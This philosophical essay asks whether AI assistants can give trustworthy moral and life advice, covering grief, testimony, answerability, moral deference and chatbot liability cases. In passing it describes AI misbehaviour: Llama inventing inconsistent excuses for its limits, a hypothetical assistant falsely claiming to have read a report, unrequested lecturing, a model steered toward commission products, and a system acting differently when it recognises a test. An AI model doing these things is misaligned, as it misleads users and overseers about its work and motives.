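In Sparrow's 2004 paper *The Turing Triage Test*, a hospital loses most of its power, and a doctor can keep only one of two patients alive. Sparrow thinks a doctor who couldn't imagine feeling remorse over this choice wouldn't have understood that it was a dilemma. He thinks the doctor must also be able to imagine someone grieving for the patient who dies. He then replaces one patient with the hospital's AI, and argues that nobody could seriously grieve for a machine without a living, expressive body and face.

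Sparrow asks whether people could grieve for a machine, so his argument must be reversed to apply to an adviser that can't grieve for people. The reversed argument is weaker than it first appears, because he says that the doctor needn't grieve herself, as long as she can conceive of someone doing so. An assistant that can explain who will miss the patient, and why, might meet that condition, though Sparrow would probably deny that it conceives of anything. In his story, the AI advises the doctor which patient is more likely to recover, and he doesn't object to her listening to it.

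The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that we grieve only for people in whom we have invested our "practical identities", Christine Korsgaard's term for the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being somebody's daughter. Emotion Researcher's *Grief and the Significance of Loss* similarly distinguishes grief from the brief sadness of breaking a favourite mug. By this standard, the dementia nurse on the bus wouldn't grieve for the daughter's father, and neither would most doctors or priests. The argument must therefore be about whether an adviser can mourn anyone, rather than whether they would mourn this particular man.

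Grief and valuing are also less closely linked than Frankfurt's remark suggests. *Grief and Recovery* (Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder 2017) discusses research showing that bereaved people often recover within two or three months. One project interviewed about 1,500 married people, followed them for nearly ten years, and found that those who coped well after a spouse's death had had marriages about as good as everyone else's. The philosopher Dan Moller accepts that such people loved their spouses, but thinks their quick recovery stops them from fully registering what they have lost. Mason and Dougherty reply that people can register a loss in other ways, for example by taking up a project the dead person cared about. They agree with the novelist Julian Barnes that pain is a proof of love, but deny that it is the only proof.

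These people all grieved for a while, and an assistant never would. The Preston-Roedders set aside survivors who feel no grief at all, but they say that someone who merely judges, in a detached way, that her husband has died may be unable to appreciate the loss. This is probably the best support for the grief argument, but it concerns people's appreciation of their own losses. An adviser has to appreciate someone else's loss, which that person can often describe. The daughter might say that her father still knows her for ten minutes at breakfast, and that this is what she would miss. An adviser who then talked only about sleep and fees would have failed her, but she could see that from the advice.

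An assistant can't give a bereaved person the company of someone who has mourned. The Preston-Roedders note that in many non-Western cultures, people care less about how sad a bereaved person feels than about whether she performs the mourning rituals that tie her to her community. An assistant can't attend a funeral with her, though it can explain what to do there.

### Growing old and depending on others

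In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre complained that moral philosophers had usually written as if they and their readers were healthy adults, and the sick and disabled were other people. Everyone starts life helpless, and many people end it that way. MacIntyre argued that we learn to reason about what is good for us only because other people look after us and correct us, and that we continue to need their correction. Good practical reasoning therefore requires what he called virtues of acknowledged dependence, which include knowing how to receive help as well as give it. As Mason and Dougherty describe his view, self-sufficiency is always an illusion, and one that can shut people out of valuable relationships.

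An adviser who had forgotten this might treat the father as a burden to place somewhere and blame the daughter's exhaustion on poor time management. Someone who expects to be old may ask what a person can decently want from their children, and see that the father's wish for a promise was not unreasonable even if his daughter can't keep it.

MacIntyre was describing how human beings come to reason well, though, and a language model learns to do so differently. It never had a childhood, but it still depended on others, because it learned about care from the writing of people who had given and received it. This may be enough for it to raise the right questions, but it can't take part in the giving and receiving MacIntyre described. A friend who sits with the daughter this week may need her help in twenty years, and both of them know it. The assistant will never need such help, so she can't return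 the favour. The advice may be no worse for that, but the exchange lacks a reciprocity that many people value.

The philosopher John Haugeland went further in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), where he said the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He argued that people understand ordinary stories partly by sensing what is at stake for the characters. He thought that only a being that cares who it is can care about things like folly, self-respect or death, and that only such a being can really read.

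If Haugeland's argument meant that machines would fail to follow stories, it was wrong, because a language model can explain why the daughter is ashamed of shouting at a man who will have forgotten it by lunch. Haugeland's defenders can still say that this isn't real understanding, but they can't then use his argument to predict that the model will misread her.

They might instead say that an adviser who doesn't care won't make an effort. That is a good reason to avoid indifferent people, but indifference, like a lack of remorse, is weaker evidence of how a machine will behave. Whether an assistant reads a care home's inspection report depends on how its developers trained it and what tools they gave it.

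### Experiences that nobody can judge beforehand

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices such as whether to have a first child. One standard way to decide is to assign each outcome a value, multiply it by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that this method fails when much of an outcome's value depends on what it will be like, which nobody can know without living through it. The experience may also change what the person cares about. A woman who doesn't want children might have one and come to love being a mother, but it isn't clear why she should now defer to the preferences she would have then.

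Paul's best-known example is someone offered the chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have all accepted and say it is wonderful. But they now have vampires' tastes, so a human can't use their enthusiasm to decide whether to join them.

Paul's argument is mainly about the position of the person who has to choose, though people could also use it against an assistant, which hasn't had any of the experiences in question. A mother knows what having a child was like for her, but she can't pass that knowledge on to a friend without children. Like Paul's vampires, she may also be judging the change by standards that it gave her. So the argument limits what any adviser can do, including one who has been through the same thing.

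Experienced people can still report what happened to them, and such reports may be more useful than people expect. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a speed-dating study in which students saw either a profile of the person they were about to meet or another student's account of the experience. The students expected the profile to be the better guide, but those who read the account predicted more accurately how their own dates would go. The study shows that someone can learn from another person's experience without having had it, but it doesn't answer Paul's argument, because a speed date doesn't change anyone's values.

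An assistant could pass on such accounts from many carers, and these might be better evidence than one aunt's word. But people who write about caring online may not be typical, and those who have made a choice they can't reverse have a motive to believe it was right. An assistant might also blend the accounts into one and hide the disagreements the daughter needs to see. It would do better to show her several real accounts, including one from a carer who kept a parent at home and was glad.

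Paul also objects to deciding by other people's results. If the daughter moved her father only because most carers in her position were satisfied afterwards, she would leave her own point of view out of a decision about her own life. Paul suggests that people should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. That question suits someone considering a first child, but it suits the daughter less well because she also has to think about her father's life, and a wish for discovery is no reason to move him.

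First-hand knowledge may matter more for closeness than for accuracy. The Scientific American article argues that people who ask for moral advice often want intimacy more than instruction, and that people become closer by confiding in each other and finding that they feel the same way. Someone who had nursed her own father could say "I shouted too", and the daughter would feel less alone, but an assistant that said this would be lying.

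### Caring without feeling

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar question an assumption behind several of these arguments, that a being must feel something to care about anything. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted someone as a person for political purposes if they had two capacities. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand and apply fair principles and be moved to act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and act on a conception of the good, a view of what is worth pursuing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system with no feelings could in principle have both.

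The hard part is being moved by a principle, rather than merely behaving as it requires. On their reading, Rawls wanted to exclude citizens who keep to fair rules only while it suits them. The important question is then whether the commitment would hold when it became inconvenient. This could be tested by running the same system through many votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, to see whether it stayed fair, although it might behave differently if it recognised the test. They treat love and loyalty similarly. Valuing people, they say, is more than having warm feelings towards them, and a stable disposition to give weight to someone's flourishing could serve the same purpose without the warmth.

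So the daughter could assess an assistant's concern for her father by a test that many affectionate relatives would fail: whether it still considers his interests when she is tired, when she plainly wants permission to move him, and when she has stopped mentioning him.

But the argument does not defend the assistants people use now. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe current systems have either capacity, and they expect developers would have to build them in deliberately. Rawls also attributed these capacities to people over a whole life, and it is hard to see how a model that runs for a few minutes could have them. The argument also does not refute Véliz. Rawls meant his conception of a person to avoid disputed theories of the mind, and hers is one of them. A state could treat an unfeeling system as a person without deciding whether the system knows what pain is.

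Some sceptics hold that only sentient beings have real understanding, much as only wine from one region is real champagne. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask what real understanding would add if an unfeeling system behaved in exactly the same way, which is a good question for people like Véliz. They answer that it would add nothing of note for fair social cooperation. The same seems true of much advice. But when the daughter stops mid-sentence and asks "do you know what I mean?", she may want to hear from someone who has felt it, which even a perfect imitation can't offer.

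### The comparison with psychopaths

The Scientific American article mentions researchers who think language models could learn to give ethical financial guidance despite being "inherently sociopathic". The phrase comes from *Generative AI from Theory to Practice*, a paper about financial advice by Lo and Ross (2024), an economist and a graduate student at MIT. They meant that a language model, unlike a typical person, can't process the world empathically. In their view, it simulates emotion shallowly from patterns in its training data, without a deep model of what other people feel. They thought this might explain why models are so glib and can argue either side of a question as if neither had any weight.

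Véliz also uses the example of psychopaths to argue that intelligence doesn't make someone a moral agent. They can be clever and report what other people consider wrong, but they have no moral convictions of their own. She admits that they can feel pain, so she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient. She adds that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion may also be necessary.

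If psychopaths gave reliably bad answers to moral questions, this would be evidence that unfeeling advisers do too. The findings are mixed. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reviews earlier experiments with moral dilemmas, some of which found that psychopathy made no difference, while others found that it made people more willing to sacrifice one person for many. It concludes that psychopathic traits affect what people choose to do but not what they judge to be right. *Rational, emotional, or both?* discusses a similar explanation, that psychopathic people may be able to tell right from wrong but be too little moved to act on it. Such a person might give a sound opinion on somebody else's dilemma, even though they would be dangerous to have as a friend.

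Other researchers doubt that the usual tests could detect the problem. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles and weren't designed to isolate judgements about causing distress. When the researchers asked separately about physical harm and emotional distress, psychopathy did affect people's judgements.

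*Psychopaths and blame* raises a doubt about an experiment in which offenders sorted forbidden acts into those that seem wrong whatever the authorities say, such as hitting someone, and those that are wrong only because a rule forbids them. The experimenters made the task easier by telling participants that exactly half the acts were of each kind. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict worse performance, but the emotional part of the score did, and intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers. The suggested explanation is that clever people can pick up patterns in how others talk about right and wrong. The same worry applies to language models, which learn from such patterns on an enormous scale. Good answers to textbook dilemmas are therefore weak evidence that an adviser will correctly judge, for example, how frightened an old man will be when he wakes in a strange room.

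The comparison is misleading in other ways. People have good reason to fear a psychopathic adviser because he has desires of his own, perhaps for the daughter's money, and little concern for others to restrain them. Lacking empathy doesn't give a language model such desires, but a company can instruct it to act much as if it had them. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, a brokerage firm could tell its model to favour products that earn commission. The danger then comes from the firm's motives, and a warmer model might only make the products easier to sell.

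Lo and Ross may also have underestimated what goes on inside the models. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite 2026 research by Sofroniew and colleagues, who argue that language models may have "functional emotions", internal representations of emotion concepts that affect what the models do. This makes "shallow simulation" a less secure description than it was in 2024, though it doesn't show that the models feel anything.

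Some human advisers also feel little while advising and are good at their work. After thirty years, a hospice doctor may not feel much when she gives a family bad news, and they may be grateful that she is calm. *Walking a fine line*, an article on whether doctors can stay empathic with a hardened heart, distinguishes affective empathy (sharing a feeling) from cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels). The doctor may have lost some of her affective empathy but kept her cognitive empathy. But she once felt more, and presumably still draws on that experience, so she isn't an example of an adviser who has never felt anything.

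Lo and Ross themselves say that many kinds of advice, including much financial advice, don't need empathy, but they still want to build some equivalent of it into future models because they think it would help a model understand its clients and earn their trust. Their more immediate worry is that a machine can give good and bad advice in the same pleasant and convincing manner. When the daughter's aunt was unsure, she probably hesitated or looked away, and the daughter would have noticed. An assistant may sound just as kind and fluent when it is guessing, so it needs to tell the daughter which parts of its advice are guesses.

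## The argument that an adviser must be answerable for what it says

The manager of the care home tells the daughter that two nurses are on duty every night. She can rely on this without checking for herself, and if she finds only one, she can demand an explanation. Some philosophers think that an adviser who could never face such a demand hasn't really told her anything, even if the words are accurate. Their argument depends little on what an adviser has felt or lived through, so it may succeed even if the arguments from remorse and suffering fail.

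### Giving one's word

Suppose the daughter sees two names beside each night on the staff rota on the manager's desk. The rota is evidence, and if she misreads it, the mistake is hers. Suppose instead that the manager tells her two people work each night. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that someone who tells another person something takes responsibility for its truth, and thereby gives the listener a reason to believe it. Philosophers call this the assurance view of testimony, using "testimony" to mean anything one person tells another.

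Moran thinks a speaker has to freely accept responsibility for what they say. Lawlor (2019), in *Telling as Joint Action*, quotes his description of the speaker as "a kind of guarantor" and his contrast between blurting something out and uttering words because someone has electrically stimulated one's brain. People are answerable for what they blurt out. A listener might learn something from the stimulated words too, but not by taking the speaker's word for it. A machine's output seems closer to the stimulated words than to blurting.

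Ordinary conversation supports the view. If the brother asks how the daughter knows about the two nurses, she can say that the manager told her, and if he doubts it, he can take it up with the manager. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, calls this passing the buck. If she had instead inferred the number from the cars in the car park, she would have to defend the reasoning herself. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling As Inviting To Trust*, similarly holds that someone who tells a listener something, rather than merely asserting it in their presence, is responsible for the trouble the listener gets into if it is wrong.

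But a guarantee doesn't make a statement true. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, accepts that an assurance can give people a practical reason to trust the speaker, but denies that it gives them a reason to think the claim is correct. He also doubts Moran's comparison between assuring and promising. A rash promise still binds, which is part of the daughter's trouble, but a careless assurance about night staff is worth very little. Moran partly agrees, since he thinks an assurance is a good reason only if the speaker is sincere and has taken proper care.

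Nickel connects responsibility with truth. Speakers who know that listeners may come back for an explanation will try to say only what they can justify, and listeners can count on this. If the manager expects the daughter to complain, he will probably check the rota before he answers. This is plausible, but on this account answerability is valuable because it makes people more reliable, and developers may be able to make an assistant reliable by other means.

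Nickel also discusses a reply from Hinchman. Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are safe to eat, and a brain scanner shows him that Serena thinks they are. Knowing this may not help him if he has just had food poisoning and his standards are stricter than hers. But if she assures him that the leftovers are safe, she is supposed to have taken his standards into account. In the same way, the manager's assurance that "he'll be safe here" ought to mean more when the manager knows that the father has twice left the house in his slippers. An assistant can also adjust its answer to what the daughter has told it, but it doesn't take responsibility for having done so properly.

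### The parrot that says "red"

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, apply a more demanding version of this idea to machines. They take it from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that asserting something means taking on commitments. Someone who says that a pipe is pure copper is committed to saying that it conducts electricity and to denying that it is aluminium, and owes reasons to anyone who disagrees. Some of the commitments concern action. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running, doesn't grasp what the words mean.

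Sparrow and Flenady then argue as follows:

1. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
2. Asserting something is an act, in which a speaker takes responsibility for justifying a claim.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and their output isn't testimony.
4. So their output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless a human being accepts responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady defend the first step with the points about faces, bodies and remorse from Sparrow's 2021 paper, but they say any other grounds for it would do. Their title alludes to the "responsibility gap", an older worry that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

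Brandom's example is a parrot trained to reliably squawk "That is red!" at red things. When a person says these words, listeners can draw conclusions from what the person said, such as that the thing isn't green. With the parrot, they can draw conclusions only from the fact that it squawked, as they might from a light sensor's reading. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like the squawk and has no conceptual content. They grant that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured, but object that it can't stop at a red light, or be held responsible for failing to. The point about stopping is weak, since driverless cars stop at red lights and a developer could connect a language model to the brakes, so their argument depends on the claim that ChatGPT can't be held responsible.

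The parrot example also suggests that the fourth step is too strong. If the parrot had been right a thousand times, a colour-blind man would be foolish to ignore it when choosing a tie, and Brandom allows him to infer that the tie is red. Sparrow and Flenady similarly say that people may form beliefs from a machine's output after watching it over time and concluding that it tracks something, provided they take responsibility for doing so. On the most plausible reading, then, the output can be good evidence, but the daughter has an instrument reading rather than somebody's word, and she has nobody to pass responsibility to. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reaches a similar position by treating conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe from which people can still learn about the world.

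*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that training gives a language model the products of people's testimony but not the standing of someone who testifies. It predicts that training preserves general patterns in what people say better than it preserves who said it or what would count against it. If an assistant trained on the writing of thousands of carers tells the daughter that most residents settle within a month, real experience may lie behind the claim, but she can't ask those carers what they meant by "settle".

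Other philosophers question the third step. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024) points out that the accepted theories commonly rule out testimony from machines, which is less surprising if philosophers built those theories around human speakers. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think people should take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions, though they find the objections weighty. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems' reports of their own inner states, argues that people who rely on a system's statements, challenge them and expect retractions already treat those statements as assertions.

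An assistant can reply to every challenge without accounting for what it said, though being able to reply does set it apart from an instrument such as a thermometer. *Chatbot apologies* describes an exchange from November 2024 in which a user asked Llama, Meta's language model, why it couldn't provide links. Llama apologised and cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a source. When the user complained that these excuses made no sense, it said instead that its training data didn't include web addresses. The user had no particular reason to believe this explanation either. People make up excuses too, but others may trust them less the next time.

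### Vouching for a machine

Sparrow and Flenady's remedy is for a person to vouch for the machine by accepting responsibility for the quality of its output. They think this has usually happened already without anyone noticing. For example, someone who trusts bathroom scales is really trusting the people who made and tested them.

Someone who vouches for a machine doesn't have to explain how it works. It may be enough to have watched it perform well over time and to have a reputation for sound judgement among people who know the subject. But if the claim is disputed, they need to give reasons for having trusted the machine, because "the machine said so" is only ever an excuse. Sparrow and Flenady also think it can be unjust to hold people responsible for output they had no means of checking. And a community may later decide that it was wrong to accept someone's vouching, much as judges revise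 earlier decisions, so people can only cover over the gap left by a machine that can't answer for what it says.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr denies that a company can answer for everything its chatbot says. Löhr imagines a home assistant sold with a warning that it needs about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Löhr thinks the maker would be responsible for a defective device, but this one isn't defective, because it is still learning. The assistant may apologise and promise to do better, but whoever makes a promise owes it to a particular person, and here nobody seems to have made one. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or accept that we have no words for what they are doing.

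Löhr excuses the company too easily. Employers can't control everything their staff say to customers either, but courts often hold them responsible for it, and this company chose to sell a product that learns by making mistakes. Löhr is right, though, that compensating someone is different from answering to them. If an assistant wrongly tells the daughter that the home will keep her father's room while he is in hospital, the company might cover her loss, but probably nobody there knows she asked.

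Someone closer to the daughter could vouch for the advice instead. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) compares a clinician who consults a general-purpose model with an arrangement that preserves the documents behind each claim, lets people contest it, and makes clear who is responsible at each stage. The model might be nearly the same in both. A dementia charity could have a nurse check the assistant's answers against the home's inspection reports and put her name to them. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that when nobody in a government office is accountable for what an AI system does, it is because of how people designed the system and the office. Likewise, a company that offers advice without a nurse to answer for it has designed its service that way. It has an obvious reason to do so, since nurses are expensive and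 can't work around the clock.

Without such arrangements, the daughter has to do most of the checking. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that better models alone can't change this. On its account, only the person who receives the output enforces its correctness, only humans are accountable, and the output has whatever standing they give it. To be committed to a claim, a speaker must be open to challenge and sanction by others and must bear the consequences. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in that position.

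But the "human side" of a conversation includes both the daughter and the company. She has a fortnight and a few conversations to go on, while the company can test its model on thousands of cases. The design of the conversation may also make it harder for her to dispute the advice. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that chatbots rarely indicate that their answers are open to dispute, and leave the work of contesting them to users.

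*Irresponsible Counselors* calls the resulting relationship "advisory intimacy without a subject". The user feels understood and supported, but responsibility is scattered among the model's designers, the provider, regulators and the user. Because people can't easily tell whether advice is good, they judge it by how fluent and confident it sounds. A hospital also divides responsibility among hundreds of people, but patients can still complain because somebody there has the job of handling complaints.

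### Weather forecasts and broken promises

So far the argument applies to weather forecasts as much as to life advice. A forecast computed by a machine isn't testimony either, yet people rely on it. Forecasts are easy to vouch for because a meteorologist can check each day's prediction against the weather. Answers to the daughter's questions about fees, falls and staffing can be checked in a fairly similar way. But if an assistant tells her that the promise no longer binds, nothing she observes the next day will show whether it was right, so anyone who vouched for that advice would have much less evidence.

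It also matters which questions she can pass on to somebody else. If her brother disputes the number of nurses, she can send him to the manager. If he asks how she could break her word to their father, she has to answer him herself. "The priest said it was all right" sounds evasive, even if the priest would gladly defend what he said, and so does "the app said so." The priest can answer for whether he listened, whether he thought to ask about a night carer, and whether he told her only what she wanted to hear.

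This suggests that a guarantor matters most for vouching that the factual parts of life advice are right and that the adviser took proper care. For the moral parts, the daughter needs reasons she can assess, and she can vouch for those herself.

However, the daughter is also exhausted and may badly want permission to move him, which makes her a poor judge of a fluent argument for doing so. An old friend who expects to hear about the decision for years has a reason to object to a bad argument, and the daughter can reproach the friend later for keeping quiet.

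### Whether answering requires remorse

Sparrow and Flenady favour a demanding account of responsibility, on which we can hold something responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse and deserving punishment, and of ourselves feeling remorse if we blamed it unjustly. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) ask for less in *AI assertion*, where they argue that an entity can make assertions only if those it deals with can sanction it. In a passage that Löhr quotes, they add that losing credibility would have to be bad for the speaker, and that nothing is bad for language models because they have no interests. Schmitz and Bryson similarly say that the law needs people to respond to penalties, and that people do so partly because they can suffer and don't want to spend their limited lives in jail.

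Companies pose a problem for the view that an adviser must be capable of remorse. A company can't feel remorse, but customers can question it, regulators can order it to correct its statements, and courts can make it pay. A defender of the requirement could object, probably correctly, that this works only because people inside the company mind losing their money and jobs, but that shows only that sanctions have to reach someone who cares about them. An assistant could meet that condition only through someone else, such as a maker who has to pay for its mistakes.

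The same is true of individual advisers. A solicitor who feels nothing for a client he misadvised is still answerable, because the client can sue him or complain to his regulator. Remorse might make him ring a client who would never have noticed the mistake. It also matters to people who have been badly advised, because many of them want to hear "I was wrong, and I'm sorry" from the person who was wrong. A company could set up a system that finds faulty answers and contacts the users who received them. This would serve much of the practical purpose of a conscience, but the company's apology would still come from people who had never spoken to the daughter.

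### "Who are you to say?"

If a friend who put her own mother in a home demands that the daughter not do the same, the daughter can reply, "you did it yourself". In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished this retort from "you're involved in it yourself", which people use against a critic who shares responsibility for the wrong.

The daughter can't accuse an assistant of having done the same to a parent, but this doesn't give it any right to reproach her. On Hall's account of blame, an assistant that belongs to no moral community has no standing to blame anyone in the first place. If it told her she should be ashamed of herself, she could dismiss the reproach as readily as she dismissed the friend's. She would still have to consider any good reasons that came with it, as she would with the friend.

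She might also say "that's easy for you to say". She could say this even to a man who has kept every promise he ever made, because they were all easy to keep, so it isn't a charge of hypocrisy. He may be right about promises, but he has no right to be severe with her.

Some charges of hypocrisy fit an assistant, because it can break a few of the rules it recommends. It might urge the daughter to be honest with her brother just after falsely claiming to have read an inspection report. She should probably still be honest with her brother, but she should stop relying on what the assistant says about the report. If the assistant warned her about people who profit from care homes while its maker took a commission from them, she could fairly say "you're involved in it yourself", though her complaint would really be about the company.

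The assistant isn't meddling when it gives advice she asked for, but her request has limits. If she asks what a night carer costs and gets two paragraphs on what children owe their parents, she can reasonably object that she didn't ask about that. Nobody can hold the assistant responsible, so she would have to blame the people who trained it to lecture her.

### Who answers in court

New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) explains that AI systems are not legal persons, so people seeking compensation have to pursue the developer, operator or company that deployed the system. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) describe the rules between developers and users as a patchwork of international agreements, national regulation, voluntary principles and each developer's terms of use.

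The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could claim the discount after booking. The airline then refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. In Sparrow and Flenady's terms, the tribunal treated the airline as having vouched for everything on its website, whether it meant to or not.

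In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a court in Georgia ruled for the company. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it, and the court ruled as it did partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's circumstances, having seen OpenAI's warnings, wouldn't have taken the output as fact. That reasoning is sensible for a professional who could check the claim in the lawsuit itself. It would be harsher on the daughter if an assistant answered her in confident detail and its maker then relied on a disclaimer in small print.

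Counsel, a magazine for barristers, raises this problem for English law. If a person gave detailed legal or medical advice for a fee, it would be odd for a general disclaimer to remove her duty. It would seem just as odd if one removed the duty of a company that charges for an assistant and advertises the assistant's expertise.

Courts have also considered chatbots as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and let claims about product defects proceed. This approach resembles Löhr's view that a company answers for the device rather than for each of its outputs, though it may still let families hold the company accountable.

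None of these cases concerned poor moral advice, and a suit over such advice would probably fail against a human adviser too. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California refused to hold pastors liable for failing to refer a suicidal man to a professional. Friends and priests mostly answer for their advice outside court, to people who know them and may stop trusting them. Users can't hold a company to account in quite the same way, so its legal duties matter more.

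### When the company fails

Even those duties are worth little if the company runs out of money. Suppose the company behind the daughter's assistant went bankrupt while several families were suing it over advice it had given. Its records of what users had confided might be among the few valuable things it had left to sell.

A buyer might take over the platform and its records and keep the service running. The daughter could then go on asking the same assistant about her father, perhaps without noticing that it had a new owner.

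Schmitz and Bryson warn governments that a provider they depend on may go bankrupt, and people who depend on an AI adviser face a similar risk. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with claims have to wait with its other creditors. The court may also approve a sale of the assistant on terms that free the buyer from old claims, so the buyer could keep running it without answering for what it said before.

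Human advisers go out of business too, but some professions plan for it. When a solicitors' firm in England closes, it must normally have insurance against claims for the next six years. Legislators could require the same of companies that sell advice from chatbots. People harmed by bad advice would then have someone to claim from, though they might still be unable to find out why the chatbot gave that advice.

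## The argument that reliability is enough

If answerability matters mainly because it makes advisers more careful, an adviser who is right just as often for some other reason should be equally good to consult. People who think reliability is enough apply the same reasoning to remorse, suffering and experience. In their view, the daughter has reason to want these in an adviser only if they improve the advice.

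### An app that is always right

Howell's imaginary app, Google Morals, is a good test of this view because he supposes that it is reliable and that people know it is. He depends on a maps app to get around New York and sees no harm in that. Similarly, someone who can't decide whether a tasty steak is worth an animal's suffering can ask Google Morals and get the right answer. Howell still thinks there is something wrong with a person who relies on it.

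Howell imagines a future brain scanner that shows what someone really thinks. It still seems odd to adopt a person's moral beliefs from the scan, so the problem can't be that the adviser might lie. The same oddness arises when the adviser is one's earlier self. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to think his wife's name was Lanie should believe it. But if he has forgotten his values and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would be strange to take up that view again just because he once held it. His earlier self had presumably loved people, suffered and felt remorse, so the trouble in this case doesn't come from an unfeeling adviser.

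Howell locates the problem with moral deference in the character of the person who defers. On his roughly Aristotelian account, a generous woman gives money away, believes that she should, wants to and feels good about it, and each of these reinforces the others. A belief taken from someone else may come without the feelings and motives. Howell compares this to accepting a knowledgeable friend's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera without wanting to hear it. Someone could likewise learn from the app that other people's needs matter as much as his own and still not care about them.

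Howell's example of a conscientious user is Gary, who wants to do right but doesn't trust his own judgement, so he looks up every moral question in the app and follows its answers. Gary has one real virtue, which is that he takes trouble to find out what he should do. But any kindness or honesty he has plays no part in his decisions. Howell doesn't conclude that Gary should stop. Young children have to defer, sociopaths often should, and so should ordinary adults who would otherwise do something wrong. Even when deferring is right, needing to do it can show that a person lacks something.

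This also explains why deference about facts troubles Howell least and deference about which values to hold troubles him most. When the daughter relies on a doctor's knowledge, or asks the priest to weigh values she already holds, her own concerns still shape the decision. But if she adopts a value she never held, none of her own feelings support it, and she won't know how to apply it next time.

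Howell's objection is about the effect on the daughter. It applies equally to a saint who gives verdicts without explanation, and it gives her no reason to prefer the priest's bare verdict to the app's. Howell also accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by deferring. An adviser could therefore be right and worth believing every time, and still leave her no better at making the next decision herself.

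### The case for deferring

Her father might reply that her moral development is not his main concern. In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes makes it admirable, or even obligatory, to defer to someone who judges better. Suppose the daughter has good reason to think she gets such questions right 70% of the time, and her aunt 85%. If she relies on her own judgement instead of deferring to her aunt, she doubles the risk of wronging her father, from 15% to 30%. She may become a better moral thinker by doing so, but her father will suffer if she is wrong.

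Other things may not be equal. A father who once asked his daughter for a promise might mind being moved less than learning that she had looked up the answer. Enoch agrees that deference seems "fishy" and explains this by the emotions that go with moral judgement. On his account, people should respond to whatever makes an act wrong, such as an old man's fear, and someone who has only heard that the act is wrong can't yet do that. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, doubts this explanation, because a person may judge a disaster in a distant country to be terrible without feeling distraught, and nobody thinks the judgement improper.

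Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that philosophers have made deference look stranger than it is by choosing strange examples. In one of her examples, a man sees a child drowning, can't decide whether to ruin his expensive suit to save the child, and phones a friend to ask. She thinks the man's ignorance is disturbing, not his reliance on the friend. Most requests for moral advice are more ordinary. A couple whose families are both helping to pay for their wedding may wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer family for more, or a journalist leaving for a war zone may wonder whether keeping quiet about it would amount to lying to her family. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust, and nobody thinks less of them for it.

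Sliwa gives two reasons why this is sensible. First, the couple would have to cover any shortfall themselves, so they may be biased. They can know this without knowing how biased they are, and they may overcorrect. A friend who doesn't share their interests can't be biased by them. Second, some people are better at drawing certain moral distinctions, much as an experienced doctor sees more in an X-ray. Someone who grew up with many siblings, for example, may be quicker to notice unfairness.

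The first reason seems to favour an assistant because it is detached: it has no wedding to pay for and won't inherit from the daughter's father. But its maker has interests, and it may have biases of its own. It satisfies the second only if reading enormous amounts about unfairness can substitute for growing up with it, and the way to test that would be to look at the quality of its judgements.

In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) defends a case in which the person who defers never sees the reasons. A man's poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview, and the man has a small flat and a baby. He could offer his floor, ask a friend with more space to put the cousin up, or strain his budget to pay for a modest hotel. He can't tell whether generosity requires the hotel, so he asks Gina, who he knows is a good judge of generosity. She tells him that the hotel would be excessive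 and that he should let his cousin choose between the friend's couch and his floor. He believes her because she is reliable, though he doesn't see why she is right.

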